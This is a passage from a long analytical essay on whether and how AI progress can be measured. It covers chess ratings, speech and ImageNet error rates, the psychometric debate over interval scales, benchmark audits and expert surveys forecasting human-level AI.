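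These results help separate the gains from software and hardware. The best home-computer program of 1997 had a rating of 2,418 on the Swedish list. Stockfish 8 on similar hardware would have had around 2,850, and the top program on the list in 2016 had 3,366. Better software accounts for about 430 points and better hardware for about 520, which is close to Grace's estimate. This division is only approximate, because it mixes rating lists and because games between versions of one program exaggerate differences. For example, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish 13 gained 631 points over Stockfish 3 in the developers' own tests but 379 on a list that included many other programs.

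Other comparisons also show a large role for software. Regan mentions an experiment in which a program on a smartphone trounced one from ten years earlier running on hardware fifty times as fast. Stockfish's developers say that version 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14, at roughly the same quality.

### Why the chess series flattens

Gains have become smaller at the top of the scale. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by 62 points a year in the 2000s and 35 a year in the 2010s. Extra computing power also adds less there. In the Stockfish 8 experiment, the first halving of thinking time lowered the program's rating by only 14 points, while the last halving lowered it by 335.

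Part of the explanation is that ratings depend on results, and good players can draw even against stronger opponents. Suppose a program draws 90% of its games against any opponent, however strong, and loses the rest. It scores 45%, and by Elo's formula even a perfect player could be rated only 35 points above it. So the Elo scale has a practical ceiling in chess, and ratings near it can flatten for the same reason as scores on a saturated benchmark. The Stockfish team still reports that version 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 points over version 18, though this again comes from a test against the developers' own earlier program.

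Experts disagreed about where the series would go even while it was rising steadily. In 1990 Hans Berliner's group concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu's group, which later built Deep Blue, projected that deeper search would lead to a rating of 3,400. Regan judged that Deep Blue landed between the two projections. It beat the world champion but was several hundred points weaker than Hsu's group had projected.

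### Grace's six domains

Chess might be exceptional, so Grace looked for similar records in other areas. Her report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute covers satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle), chess, Go, factoring large numbers, simulating physics, optimising plans and schedules, and machine learning. She collected competition results, rating lists and published comparisons. To estimate how much algorithms contributed, she subtracted the improvement that faster hardware alone would have brought from the total improvement.

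In many of these areas, the gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as the gains from hardware. Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, where a stone is a handicap of one free move for the weaker player. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. Progress in chess, Go and factoring varied a lot from year to year but was fairly consistent over periods of a few years.

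Records of AI progress may overstate it, because people keep track of the tasks on which machines improve and forget the others. Grace advised readers to treat many of her estimates as optimistic for this reason. Her data on satisfiability programs show how large the effect can be. Programs improved by 5 to 15% a year in competitions whose organisers chose the problems before anyone knew the results. The computer scientist João Marques-Silva instead picked problems afterwards to illustrate fast progress, and one of them took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001.

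Some well-known claims rest on examples of the second kind. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes advisers to the US President, who wrote in 2010 that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Their main example was a production-planning problem that computers could solve 43 million times faster after 15 years. Hardware contributed a factor of 1,000 and algorithms a factor of 43,000. Grace's wider sample shows nothing close to that ratio of algorithmic to hardware gains.

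Some tasks have stalled. Marques-Silva's tables include a problem called c6288, which no solver finished within the time limit in either 1994 or 2008. Information extraction, in which a program pulls facts out of news stories, improved almost as slowly. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told a colleague of Grace's that a student's program from 1979 got about 40% of the facts right, and that the best systems some 35 years later scored in the mid-60s. He warned that the numbers were not comparable, since the early program was a toy, but researchers had worked intensively on the problem for at least 20 years and made little progress. He thought most tasks in vision and language followed this pattern, with easy early gains and then a plateau well below human ability.

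This is Dreyfus's picture of the field, and in 2013 the evidence from machine learning seemed to support it. Grace found "steeply diminishing progress" in percentage accuracy in many areas, though some vision tasks had recently sped up. AI Impacts later added a note to her findings that machine learning had generally made more progress since then. Extending the plateaus of 2013 would have produced badly wrong forecasts for speech and images. The objection about selection weakens the claim that progress is steady everywhere, but a task that has stalled for decades can start improving again.

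### Speech recognition

Researchers measure speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says 100 words and the system gets five wrong, leaves out two and adds one, the rate is 8%.

IBM reported that its systems' error rate on telephone conversations fell from 43% in 1995 to 15.2% in 2004 and 5.5% in 2017. The recordings changed over that period, so these figures are less comparable with one another than those for chess. In 2012 the speech researcher Roger Moore argued that progress was slowing and that errors in conversational speech were approaching a floor of 20 to 50%. The best systems were already a little below that range on telephone calls, and in 2016 Microsoft reported 5.9%, the same rate it measured for professional transcribers. A year later, Microsoft's system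 reached 5.1%, which was IBM's estimate for humans. These results disprove the floor only for telephone calls, which are easier to transcribe than, say, a meeting recorded from across the room.

Moore had earlier extrapolated in the opposite direction, using studies of broadcast news in which the error rate fell along a straight line as the amount of training data grew exponentially. By extending the lines, he calculated that systems would make no errors after training on 600,000 to 10 million hours of recordings. In 2022 OpenAI trained its Whisper system on 680,000 hours, and it still makes mistakes. A falling straight line eventually reaches zero, but real error rates tend to shrink by a proportion of what remains.

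### ImageNet and Constantin's change of mind

The same question about percentages came up for image recognition. From 2010 to 2017, teams competed each year to classify photographs from a collection called ImageNet into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the system's five best guesses.

| Year | Winner's error rate | Fall in percentage points | Halvings of the error rate |
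|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| 2012 | 15.3% | 10.5 | 0.75 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 3.6 | 0.39 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 0.7 | 0.38 |

Sarah Constantin, who had collected performance trends for many AI tasks, first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing because accuracy rose by fewer percentage points each year. She changed her mind in 2017. Accuracy has to level off near 100% however fast systems improve, so she decided that the negative logarithm of the error rate was a more meaningful measure. On that scale, halving errors at regular intervals produces a straight line. She replotted results for six sets of images, and all of them rose over time, except possibly a set of handwritten digits. Some of the trends were clearly straight, as was the trend for ImageNet.

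In the table, whether progress sped up or slowed down depends on the scale. The error rate fell by 5.5 points a year between 2010 and 2013, and by only 2.4 points a year over the next four years. On a logarithmic scale, which counts halvings of the error rate, progress sped up from 0.42 halvings a year to 0.59. But progress in the last two years looks slow on either scale.

The right scale still depends on what the user wants, as it did for the two engineers Fogelson and colleagues imagined. Constantin thought more computation would keep bringing steady improvements, at least for a while, in narrow tasks where deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) already worked. She did not expect the improvements to speed up.

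ImageNet also shows that calling progress "steady" can hide a change of method. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team won with a deep neural network. Yann LeCun wrote in an email, which Grace quotes, that the whole field was stunned that they got 15% error when everyone else was at 25%. The error rate went through nearly six times as many halvings that year as the year before. Defenders of steady progress can point out that 2014 and 2015 were just as good, so 2012 was the start of a faster period rather than one lucky year. But nobody could have predicted that faster period by extending the line from 2010 to 2011.

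### EFF's project and the AI Index

By 2017 several people were keeping records like these, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, tried to combine them. Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, merged the collections of Grace and Constantin with the Swedish chess ratings, speech error rates and many other sources. They divided AI into problems, gave each problem one or more metrics, and recorded individual systems' scores with their dates. They also marked which problems most capable people can solve, which only the best people or organisations can, and which nobody can.

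This design partly answers the objection about selection, because the list included problems that machines were doing badly on. Eckersley and Nasser called writing computer programs from ordinary descriptions "a very unsolved problem". They also recorded that a system called Aristo answered about 61% of elementary-school science questions without diagrams, and 58% at middle-school level. Two years later, Aristo scored more than 90% on an eighth-grade science exam, also without diagrams, and language models now write a lot of working code. These two examples are not a fair sample of the list, but Eckersley and Nasser had listed both problems as unsolved before the progress happened.

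EFF's project was active only during 2017, and the page is now an archive. Researchers at Stanford University started the AI Index that same year, and it became a regular report covering test scores, research papers, investment and public opinion. It has had to change its tests. The 2023 edition reported that many of the standard benchmarks were saturated, and later editions have relied more on newer, harder ones. Readers can find the state of the field in any edition, but they can't follow one test through all of them as they can with chess.

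### The AI effect

Defenders of this view also use the AI effect to explain why so much measured progress has impressed people so little. The AI effect is the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. If people judge AI only by what it still can't do, it will always seem to have made no progress. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described how critics responded to each success by saying that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

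Chess is the standard example. AI Impacts describes how Alan Turing and Claude Shannon connected whether machines could think with whether they could play chess. Shannon hoped that chess would "act as a wedge in attacking other problems". When Deep Blue won, many people decided that chess required only fast calculation.

It was not necessarily unfair to discount chess as a test of intelligence after Deep Blue won. People had taken chess as a sign of general intelligence because they believed nobody could play it well without being intelligent in other ways too. Deep Blue showed that this belief was false, which was a good reason to trust the test less. The complaint is stronger against critics who discount a test after every success and never say beforehand what would convince them. A list such as EFF's helps because it records what people in 2017 thought a machine with general intelligence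 should be able to do.

### Narrow gains and general ability

The AI effect does not answer the objection that many narrow gains need not add up to general ability. Assuming that they do would be the first-step fallacy applied to the whole collection of series. Chess programs gained about 2,000 Elo points over half a century without getting any better at recognising speech. If every task needs its own program, then steady progress on a hundred tasks is little evidence of progress on the next one.

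One problem on EFF's list is to build a single system that can solve all the other solved problems in the document, which Eckersley and Nasser marked as unsolved in 2017. The record since then supports the case for steady improvement more than the older series do. Deep neural networks brought the gains in both speech and images, so progress on those tasks was not independent. In the 2020s, single language models began to translate, answer science questions, describe pictures and write programs, all of which had separate entries on EFF's list. These models still don't handle everything on the list equally well. For example, people who want the strongest chess player use Stockfish instead.

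A single system's improvement across many tasks is more relevant to general intelligence than improvement at chess. But systems that can do many tasks are recent, and measures of their overall ability, such as the ECI, cover only a few years. The data series that span decades describe narrow programs, so the steady rise in chess ratings over 60 years is not enough to show that general systems improve steadily too.

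## The case that AI systems can be ranked but progress cannot be measured

Some people accept that AI systems keep getting better but deny that anyone can say by how much. In their view, test scores only rank systems. Claims that AI is "accelerating" or "hitting a wall" would then have no fixed meaning, because they compare the sizes of improvements. The same objection applies to claims that AI has made little progress or that it has improved steadily.

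A ranking of AI systems is enough to compare some amounts of progress. If the best AI system improved every year from 2022 to 2026, the improvement over those four years must be larger than the improvement from 2023 to 2025, because the longer period contains the shorter one. But we can't tell from a ranking whether AI improved more from 2022 to 2024 than from 2024 to 2026, and claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down require that kind of comparison.

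### From a test score to what people care about

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, sets out this argument in detail. A good vertical axis for a chart of AI progress would be an interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Lewis thinks that nobody has one, for roughly these reasons:

1. A score records how a system did on particular questions. People use it to estimate a skill, such as answering maths questions in general.
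2. They then use that skill to estimate what they really care about, such as being good at maths.
3. A ranking can survive both steps even if the connections are loose. Whoever scores higher is probably better.
4. The sizes of the gaps survive only if both connections are almost exact.
5. For AI, the connections are not close to exact, so scores can show which system is better but not how much better.

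Suppose three people take a maths test and score 6, 4 and 3 out of 10. The person who scored 6 is probably the best at maths. But we can't conclude from the scores that she is 50% better than the person who scored 4, or that the gap in ability between those two is exactly twice the gap between the people who scored 4 and 3.

Sometimes a measurement is close enough to the ability we care about to show how large a gap is. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because the time gives the speed directly and speed is what people mean by "fast". In football, Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than a child in a playground, but there is no unit for these gaps. A player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. The size of the gap also depends on what is measured. Zidane did not run ten times as fast or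 kick ten times as hard as other professionals, but the best players can earn many times as much as the rest and win far more championships.

Lewis asks for an almost exact connection because even a very high correlation is not enough. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 20 to 40, 60 and 80 over three years, and the ability that people care about is proportional to either the square of the score or its square root. The table shows the score and both versions of the ability on a scale from 0 to 100.

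| Quantity | First year's gain | Second year's gain | Third year's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ability, if it follows the square of the score | 12 | 20 | 28 |
| Ability, if it follows the square root | 18.5 | 14.2 | 12.0 |

In both cases the correlation between score and ability is at least 0.98. Yet while the score rises steadily, growth in ability speeds up in one case and slows down in the other. For the same reason, agreement between tests can show that they measure the same ability, but not that they measure it in equal units.

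The connection may also differ between uses. Lewis suggests that an autopilot that is right 99% of the time may be as useless as one that is right 90% of the time, so almost all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. A system that sometimes makes scientific breakthroughs would be enormously valuable even if it usually failed, and a higher success rate would add less.

Lewis credits Lizka Vaintrob with comparing benchmarks to funhouse mirrors, which stretch some parts of a figure and shrink others. Her example in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is FrontierMath, which had 300 difficult maths problems when she wrote. If a new model scores 20 percentage points higher than the last one, it has solved 60 more problems. Its mathematical ability may have grown a great deal, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required.

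Vaintrob is less worried about measures with natural units, such as Elo ratings and the length of task a system can complete. Lewis doubts that these help. Elo ratings do have equal units, but they measure the odds of winning. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob, and the two keep applying for the same jobs. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, so her "job rating" will be far above Bob's. If the employer notices only differences of at least 50%, their ratings will be close together, even though Alice is still 10% more productive. Lewis's detailed objections to task length and to the ECI concern how METR and Epoch AI construct them.

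### Michell's challenge to psychometrics

Lewis draws on the Australian psychologist Joel Michell, who has made a similar argument about psychological tests since the 1990s. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), Michell distinguished two tasks that scientists must complete: showing that an attribute is a quantity and finding a way to measure it. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he accused specialists in psychological testing of never seriously attempting the first task and of ignoring that they had not.

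Lengths are quantities because they add up. If one plank is longer than another, some third length makes up exactly the difference. People's abilities can be ranked, but it does not follow that they add up. Michell (2008) points out in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* that psychologists cannot say what would make the ability needed for one question exactly double the ability needed for another.

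Alfred Binet, who devised the first intelligence scale, said that it classified people and did not measure their intelligence. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, traces his reasoning to the idea that the levels of an attribute can be ordered even when the differences between them are of different kinds. Someone who learns to count, then to solve equations and then to write proofs gets better at maths each time. If these are different kinds of improvement, they have no common unit. If AI capability is like this, better benchmarks will not produce an interval scale, because there is no quantity to measure.

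Defenders of psychological testing usually point to item response models, which estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In the simplest one, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))),

where *a* is the person's ability and *d* the difficulty of the question. This has the same form as the Elo formula, with the question as the opponent. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, someone one unit better has 73%, and someone two units better has 88%.

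Michell found that these units come entirely from how often people unexpectedly get a question right or wrong. Suppose researchers removed every source of error, so that each person always solved the questions within their ability and never solved the others. A person who solved the ten easiest questions would then be better than one who solved the nine easiest, but nobody could say by how much. Oddly, better measurement would therefore destroy the interval scale. Lewis suggests a possible answer, that success may really be a matter of chance at a given level of ability. Partial success rates would then carry information that pass-or-fail results do not, but only if the variation comes from the ability and not from flaws in the test.

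Michell also described how researchers could look for a quantity by comparing how a more able person does on a harder question with how a less able person does on an easier one. Order alone does not predict the result. Researchers could make the same comparison with AI models. Suppose a middling model does at least as well on hard questions as a weak model does on medium ones, and a strong model does at least as well on medium questions as the middling model does on easy ones. If gaps in ability and difficulty add up, the strong model must do at least as well on hard questions as the weak model does on easy ones. If it does worse, the gaps don't add up on that test.

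Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied that researchers routinely check item response models against data and often reject them. They accepted that such a check cannot test on its own the assumption that ability is a quantity, because it also tests the shape of the curve and the assumption that only one ability matters, but they argued that scientists never test any hypothesis in isolation. They added that an ability could be a quantity and still fail Michell's test, for instance if abler people tended to read a more complicated answer into one of the questions. Michell replied, in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, that he had accused the researchers, not their models.

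Borsboom and Mellenbergh have a good answer to the charge of bad science, but a model that fits the data still does not determine the size of a unit. Michell rewrites Rasch's formula by replacing ability *a* with A = e^a and difficulty *d* with D = e^d, so that P = A / (A + D). Every probability stays the same, so no data could be evidence for one version over the other. But abilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the new one, so steady progress on the old scale is exponential progress on the new one.

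The psychologist Susan Embretson, whom Michell quotes, conceded that such abilities have "no natural metric". She defended the original scale because equal gaps on it always mean the same change in the odds of solving a question. That is a reasonable defence of the scale as a measure of success on test questions, but it leaves open how that success relates to ability, which is Lewis's objection. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes leaderboards as ordinal and gives a capability score from an item response model only as a "hypothetical" example of an interval scale.

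### Costa's audit of the evidence

Even someone who rejects Michell's argument needs comparable data to measure a trend. Costa looked for such data up to 12 August 2026 and found very little. His audit is a single-author preprint, and he selected the 62 systems himself, so his percentages describe his sample, not the whole field.

He had hoped to relate training compute to METR's time horizon (the length of task a system can complete), but only seven systems had both figures. All 35 open systems had a compute estimate but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026.

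Costa also counted 71 quantitative results and found that 52 of them, or 73.2%, came from METR's programme. Sixteen sources contributed at least one result, but by a standard index of concentration, the results were about as concentrated as if 1.85 sources had contributed equally. If METR's tasks favoured work at which AI was improving unusually fast, all 52 results would share that bias. Costa does not blame METR for this, and says that other organisations need to run overlapping programmes.

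He also checked whether old and new versions of a test use the same units by fitting a straight line to the scores of systems that had taken both. A slope of 1 means that the new version shifts every score by the same amount, so the gaps between systems don't change. For seven systems that METR measured with versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its test, the slope was 1.206 on a scale of doublings, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. When he left out any one system, the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275.

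A slope other than 1 is a problem because an hour should mean the same in both versions of METR's test. It would be harmless if the unit were arbitrary, as it is when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. With a slope of 1.206, a system with twice another's time horizon on the old version has about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. For the same systems, a trend that doubled every seven months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one. Someone who used old results for early systems and new results for later ones would see an acceleration caused by the change of test.

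When he compared six systems on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the slope depended on how he expressed the scores. The probit scale in the table converts percentages using the normal curve, and log-odds do the same with a slightly different curve.

| How Costa expressed the scores | Slope |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.976 |
| Probit | 1.043 |
| Percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

The log-odds slope looks close to 1, but its confidence interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159. With so few systems, Costa had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the slope differed from 1 by about 25% or more. He estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 systems for the MMLU comparison and 31 for METR's. The near match on MMLU is therefore weak evidence that the two tests share a unit, while the mismatch on METR's test is somewhat better evidence that its versions do not share one.

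Costa does not conclude that forecasting is impossible. He proposes five questions about any forecast that gives a date:

1. Does it say exactly what ability it is about, and for which tasks or systems?
2. Do enough systems have data on both the predictor and the outcome?
3. Has the forecaster converted scores between versions of a test, or just joined them together?
4. Does the record include the instructions, tools and computation that the testers used?
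5. Does the margin of error allow for results that come from the same source or that nobody has replicated?

These questions are useful whatever one thinks of Michell's argument, because a forecast can fail them even if AI capability is a quantity.

### The comparison with temperature

Temperature was once hard to measure too. According to *Activation and Alignment* (2026), a paper on the causes of the Scientific Revolution, Galileo built a thermoscope around 1593 that showed expansion with heat but had no numbers. The physician Santorio Santorio added a scale around 1610 and used it to study fevers. But the units on a scale are not necessarily equal. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly unevenly, so thermometers that use them disagree, and nobody could check which was right without an accurate thermometer to compare them with.

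In *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists escaped this circle by alternately improving their instruments and their theory. They saw from disagreements between thermometers how much a reliable liquid mattered, and they learned more about temperature itself by trying to calibrate the thermometers. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) draws on Chang's work to recommend the same approach for AI.

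Lewis thinks AI could follow this path, and that its researchers have some advantages over psychologists. An AI model doesn't get tired, and researchers can reset and retest it. But he expects the process to be harder than it was for temperature. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed only slightly, whereas one measure of AI can show steady growth and another exponential growth. AI also has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water, and people design new benchmarks to suit the models available at the time.

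A commenter on Lewis's essay objected that even the temperature scale is partly a choice. Cooling something by one degree near absolute zero is far harder than cooling it from 285 to 284 kelvins, so one could argue that the degrees are not equal. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) likewise says that many scales rest on consensus. This is a fair point against anyone who demands a scale dictated by nature. But physicists have good reasons for their choice, because simple laws about gases and heat hold when temperature is measured in kelvins. Researchers have not yet found laws that would single out one scale of AI capability.

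### Forecasts and decisions without an interval scale

A forecaster can avoid much of the problem by predicting when a concrete event will happen, such as an AI system first passing a named exam. Anyone can check whether it has happened without needing a unit of ability. Vaintrob accepts benchmarks for this purpose. If the forecaster gets the date by extending a line through past scores, the choice of scale still matters, since the same three scores can put a threshold one year away on one scale and four years away on another. But the scale only has to be one on which scores have followed a regular trend, even if its units don't represent equal amounts of ability. A forecaster can test for such a trend by fitting the line to early data and comparing it with later scores.

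Lewis warns that this can shift the difficulty to interpreting the threshold. A forecaster may correctly predict when AI will reach some score but be wrong that a system with that score can replace an engineer. Although forecasting the score doesn't require an interval scale, the claim about replacing an engineer needs evidence from actual engineering work.

People can also compare the sizes of some gaps without measuring them. In Lewis's example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly much larger than the first. He finds such judgements harder when the gaps are similar, or when countries fall short of democracy in different ways, as Singapore and Serbia do.

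This weakens the strongest version of his conclusion, because a claim that progress has sped up only requires a later gap to be larger than an earlier one. Some claims of this kind hold on every reasonable scale. On ImageNet, for example, the error rate fell much more in 2012 than in 2011, whether measured in percentage points or in halvings, though over longer periods the comparison depends on the scale. Claims about general capability are even harder to defend, because people must also decide how much each ability counts.

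Many decisions do not depend on such claims. Lewis suggests asking narrower questions and answering each with whatever evidence suits it, though he considers money the least bad measure of AI's overall importance. A government worried about AI and cyberattacks can track the number of incidents, the price of insurance and the results of hacking tests without a unit of general capability.

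## How much of the distance researchers think has been covered

Someone who distrusts test scores can instead ask AI researchers how far their field has come. A person who has worked on a problem for twenty years knows what programs could do at the start, what they can do now, and roughly what people can do. The economist Robin Hanson used such judgements to estimate when AI will reach human level. Larger surveys have since repeated his question or asked researchers to predict the date directly.

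### Hanson's question

Hanson was an AI researcher until 1993, and in 2012 he returned to a conference for specialists in probability and AI. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that the areas he knew best had come 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

If a field covers a share *f* of the distance in *t* years and continues at the same rate, the rest will take

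t(1 − f)/f years.

If 5% of the distance was covered in twenty years, the rest would take 20 × 0.95/0.05, or 380 years, at the same pace. If 10% was covered, the rest would take 180 years. Hanson concluded in 2012 that AI probably had at least a century to go. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he wrote that half of the subfields would need two to four centuries, and that a broadly capable AI would probably take longer because it needs most of them.

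Between 2012 and 2017, Hanson put the question to about 15 researchers he met at conferences and private events. He asked about each subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because people looking back can pick areas that happened to do well. The table shows some of the answers and the time left according to the formula.

| Researcher | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Years left |
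|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie (2013) | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Murray Shanahan (2012) | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell (2012) | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar (2014) | Robotic grasping | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Thore Husfeldt (2017) | Explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

Most researchers said that between 5 and 10% of the distance had been covered. Two said that programs for constraint satisfaction, which includes problems such as drawing up a timetable, had already matched people twenty years before. At the low end of the range, an answer of 2% instead of 1% brings the predicted date forward by a thousand years.

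AI Impacts has published two different counts of how many of these people had noticed acceleration. The summary in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) gives the number as one. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives the number as four of the nine who commented on the pace (44%), with three reporting a steady pace and two a slowdown. The first page dates from December 2014, when Dollar was the only one who had reported acceleration. Hanson added three more in 2015 and 2016, and AI Impacts put them in the page's table but didn't update the summary. All three said the acceleration had begun only in the last few years, so in about 2011 at the earliest, which fits the rise of deep learning.

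### The same question in a larger survey

In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers which area they had worked in longest, how long they had worked in it, and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. It then applied Hanson's formula to 107 answers and counted the remaining years from 2020.

| Group | Answers | Median years left from 2020 |
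|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey | about 15 people | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| At least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| Answered about machine learning as a whole | unclear | 32 |
| Answered about a narrower subfield | unclear | 44 |

AI Impacts gives the sizes of the last two groups as 69 and 70, which add up to more than the total. An answer of 5% in 2012 implies 380 more years, and eight of those had passed by 2020, leaving 372.

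The tenfold difference between 372 and 36 comes partly from respondents' experience. Hanson questioned only people with twenty years in their field, and the longer people in the 2016 survey had worked in theirs, the further away human level appeared. AI Impacts suggests that either most of the progress was recent, so veterans average the fast years with many slow ones, or newcomers overestimate the significance of recent progress. In support of the first explanation, 67% of respondents in the 2016 survey said that progress in their area was accelerating.

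The arithmetic could also produce this pattern if people choose a round number without thinking much about how long they have been in the field. An answer of 20% implies another 20 years if it comes from someone with five years in the field, but another 80 if it comes from someone with twenty. Neither survey can rule this out.

Experience does not explain why the figure for the 2016 veterans was still 142 years rather than 372. Eight people are too few for a reliable median. Hanson also talked to people in subfields such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which none of the machine learning researchers named as their own.

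The researchers' answers also conflict. Machine learning as a whole should reach human level only once each part has, so the whole should take at least as long as the parts. But their answers imply that the whole will take 12 years less.

### Problems with extrapolating a share

Hanson's question assumes that researchers can measure the distance to human level and say what share of it has been covered. That requires an interval scale, which Lewis thinks nobody has. IBM's speech recognition results show how much the choice of scale can matter. Between 1995 and 2004 the error rate fell from 43% to 15.2%, compared with a human rate of 5.1%. By 2004, the field had covered 73% of the distance if measured in percentage points, or 49% if measured in halvings of the error rate. The formula then puts human level about three years away on the first scale and about nine on the second. It took 13 years,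 though the test recordings changed in the meantime.

Here the formula was too optimistic on both scales. But it will be far too pessimistic if progress is exponential and people judge it by its absolute size. Suppose some ability doubles every two years and has to grow 1,024-fold, which takes twenty years. After ten years it has grown 32-fold, and an observer would say it has come 3% of the way. The rest would take 320 years by the formula, but it takes ten.

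Hanson's phrase "current rates of progress" has a related problem. During the years he asked about, researchers' computers kept getting faster. If computing power grows a thousandfold every twenty years, which is about one doubling every two years, it will grow by a factor of 10⁵⁶ in 372 years, which is physically impossible. Its growth must therefore slow long before then, and either AI will already have reached human level or progress will become even slower than Hanson assumed. People who think computing power is the main obstacle will find the first outcome more likely, while those who think researchers lack the right ideas can accept the second. Someone who agrees with Dreyfus about the first-step fallacy would deny that the 5 or 10% covered any of the distance.

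It is also unclear which subfield should set the date. AI Impacts used the median subfield. If AI has to match people at everything, the slowest subfield sets the date, which is almost 4,000 years away by Husfeldt's answer. If strength in a few important subfields is enough, human-level AI could arrive much earlier. AI Impacts adds that some of the necessary subfields may not exist yet, so nobody could have given estimates for them.

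Another assumption, that each subfield will continue at its own pace, now looks less plausible. Henry Kautz told Hanson in 2016 that work on language had come 10% of the way in twenty years, with a noticeable acceleration in the last five. At the average rate, it would have covered another 5% by 2026, but the language models of those ten years seem to represent much more progress than that. Neural networks also improved speech and image recognition, so separate extrapolations for these subfields would also have underestimated progress.

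A general method can help some subfields more than others. Dollar's low estimate for robotic grasping may have held up better than Kautz's for language, since robots still struggle to handle unfamiliar objects. The answers Hanson collected are therefore more useful for comparing subfields than for predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

### Asking for a date

The 2016 survey also asked directly when machines would reach "high-level machine intelligence", meaning they could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years, or 2056, the same year AI Impacts had calculated from the shares. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because both dates are based on answers to the same survey, and other ways of asking for the date gave less consistent results.

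In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) knew of 19 surveys of this kind, the first from 1972. Respondents to their own survey, from 2019, gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts, which has repeated its 2016 survey three times, asks about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

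| Survey | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | more than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 survey's date for tasks is given here as 2061, not 2056, because 2061 combines the whole range of answers. AI Impacts combines them by fitting a curve to each person's answers, and because every curve eventually reaches 100%, the method excludes the possibility that AI never can do the tasks. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* originally put the date at 2059, 37 years away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) recalculated that date as 2060 after cleaning the data. The 2024 paper also reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

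AI Impacts asked the questions for its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026, so the answers don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts found people to invite through six scientific venues where these companies now publish less.

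### How the wording changes the date

In 2023, researchers' forecasts for when machines could do every task and every occupation were 69 years apart. This is surprising because an occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Different people answered the two questions, so individual researchers did not necessarily contradict themselves. But the groups were large and AI Impacts assigned people to them at random, so differences between the groups probably don't explain the gap.

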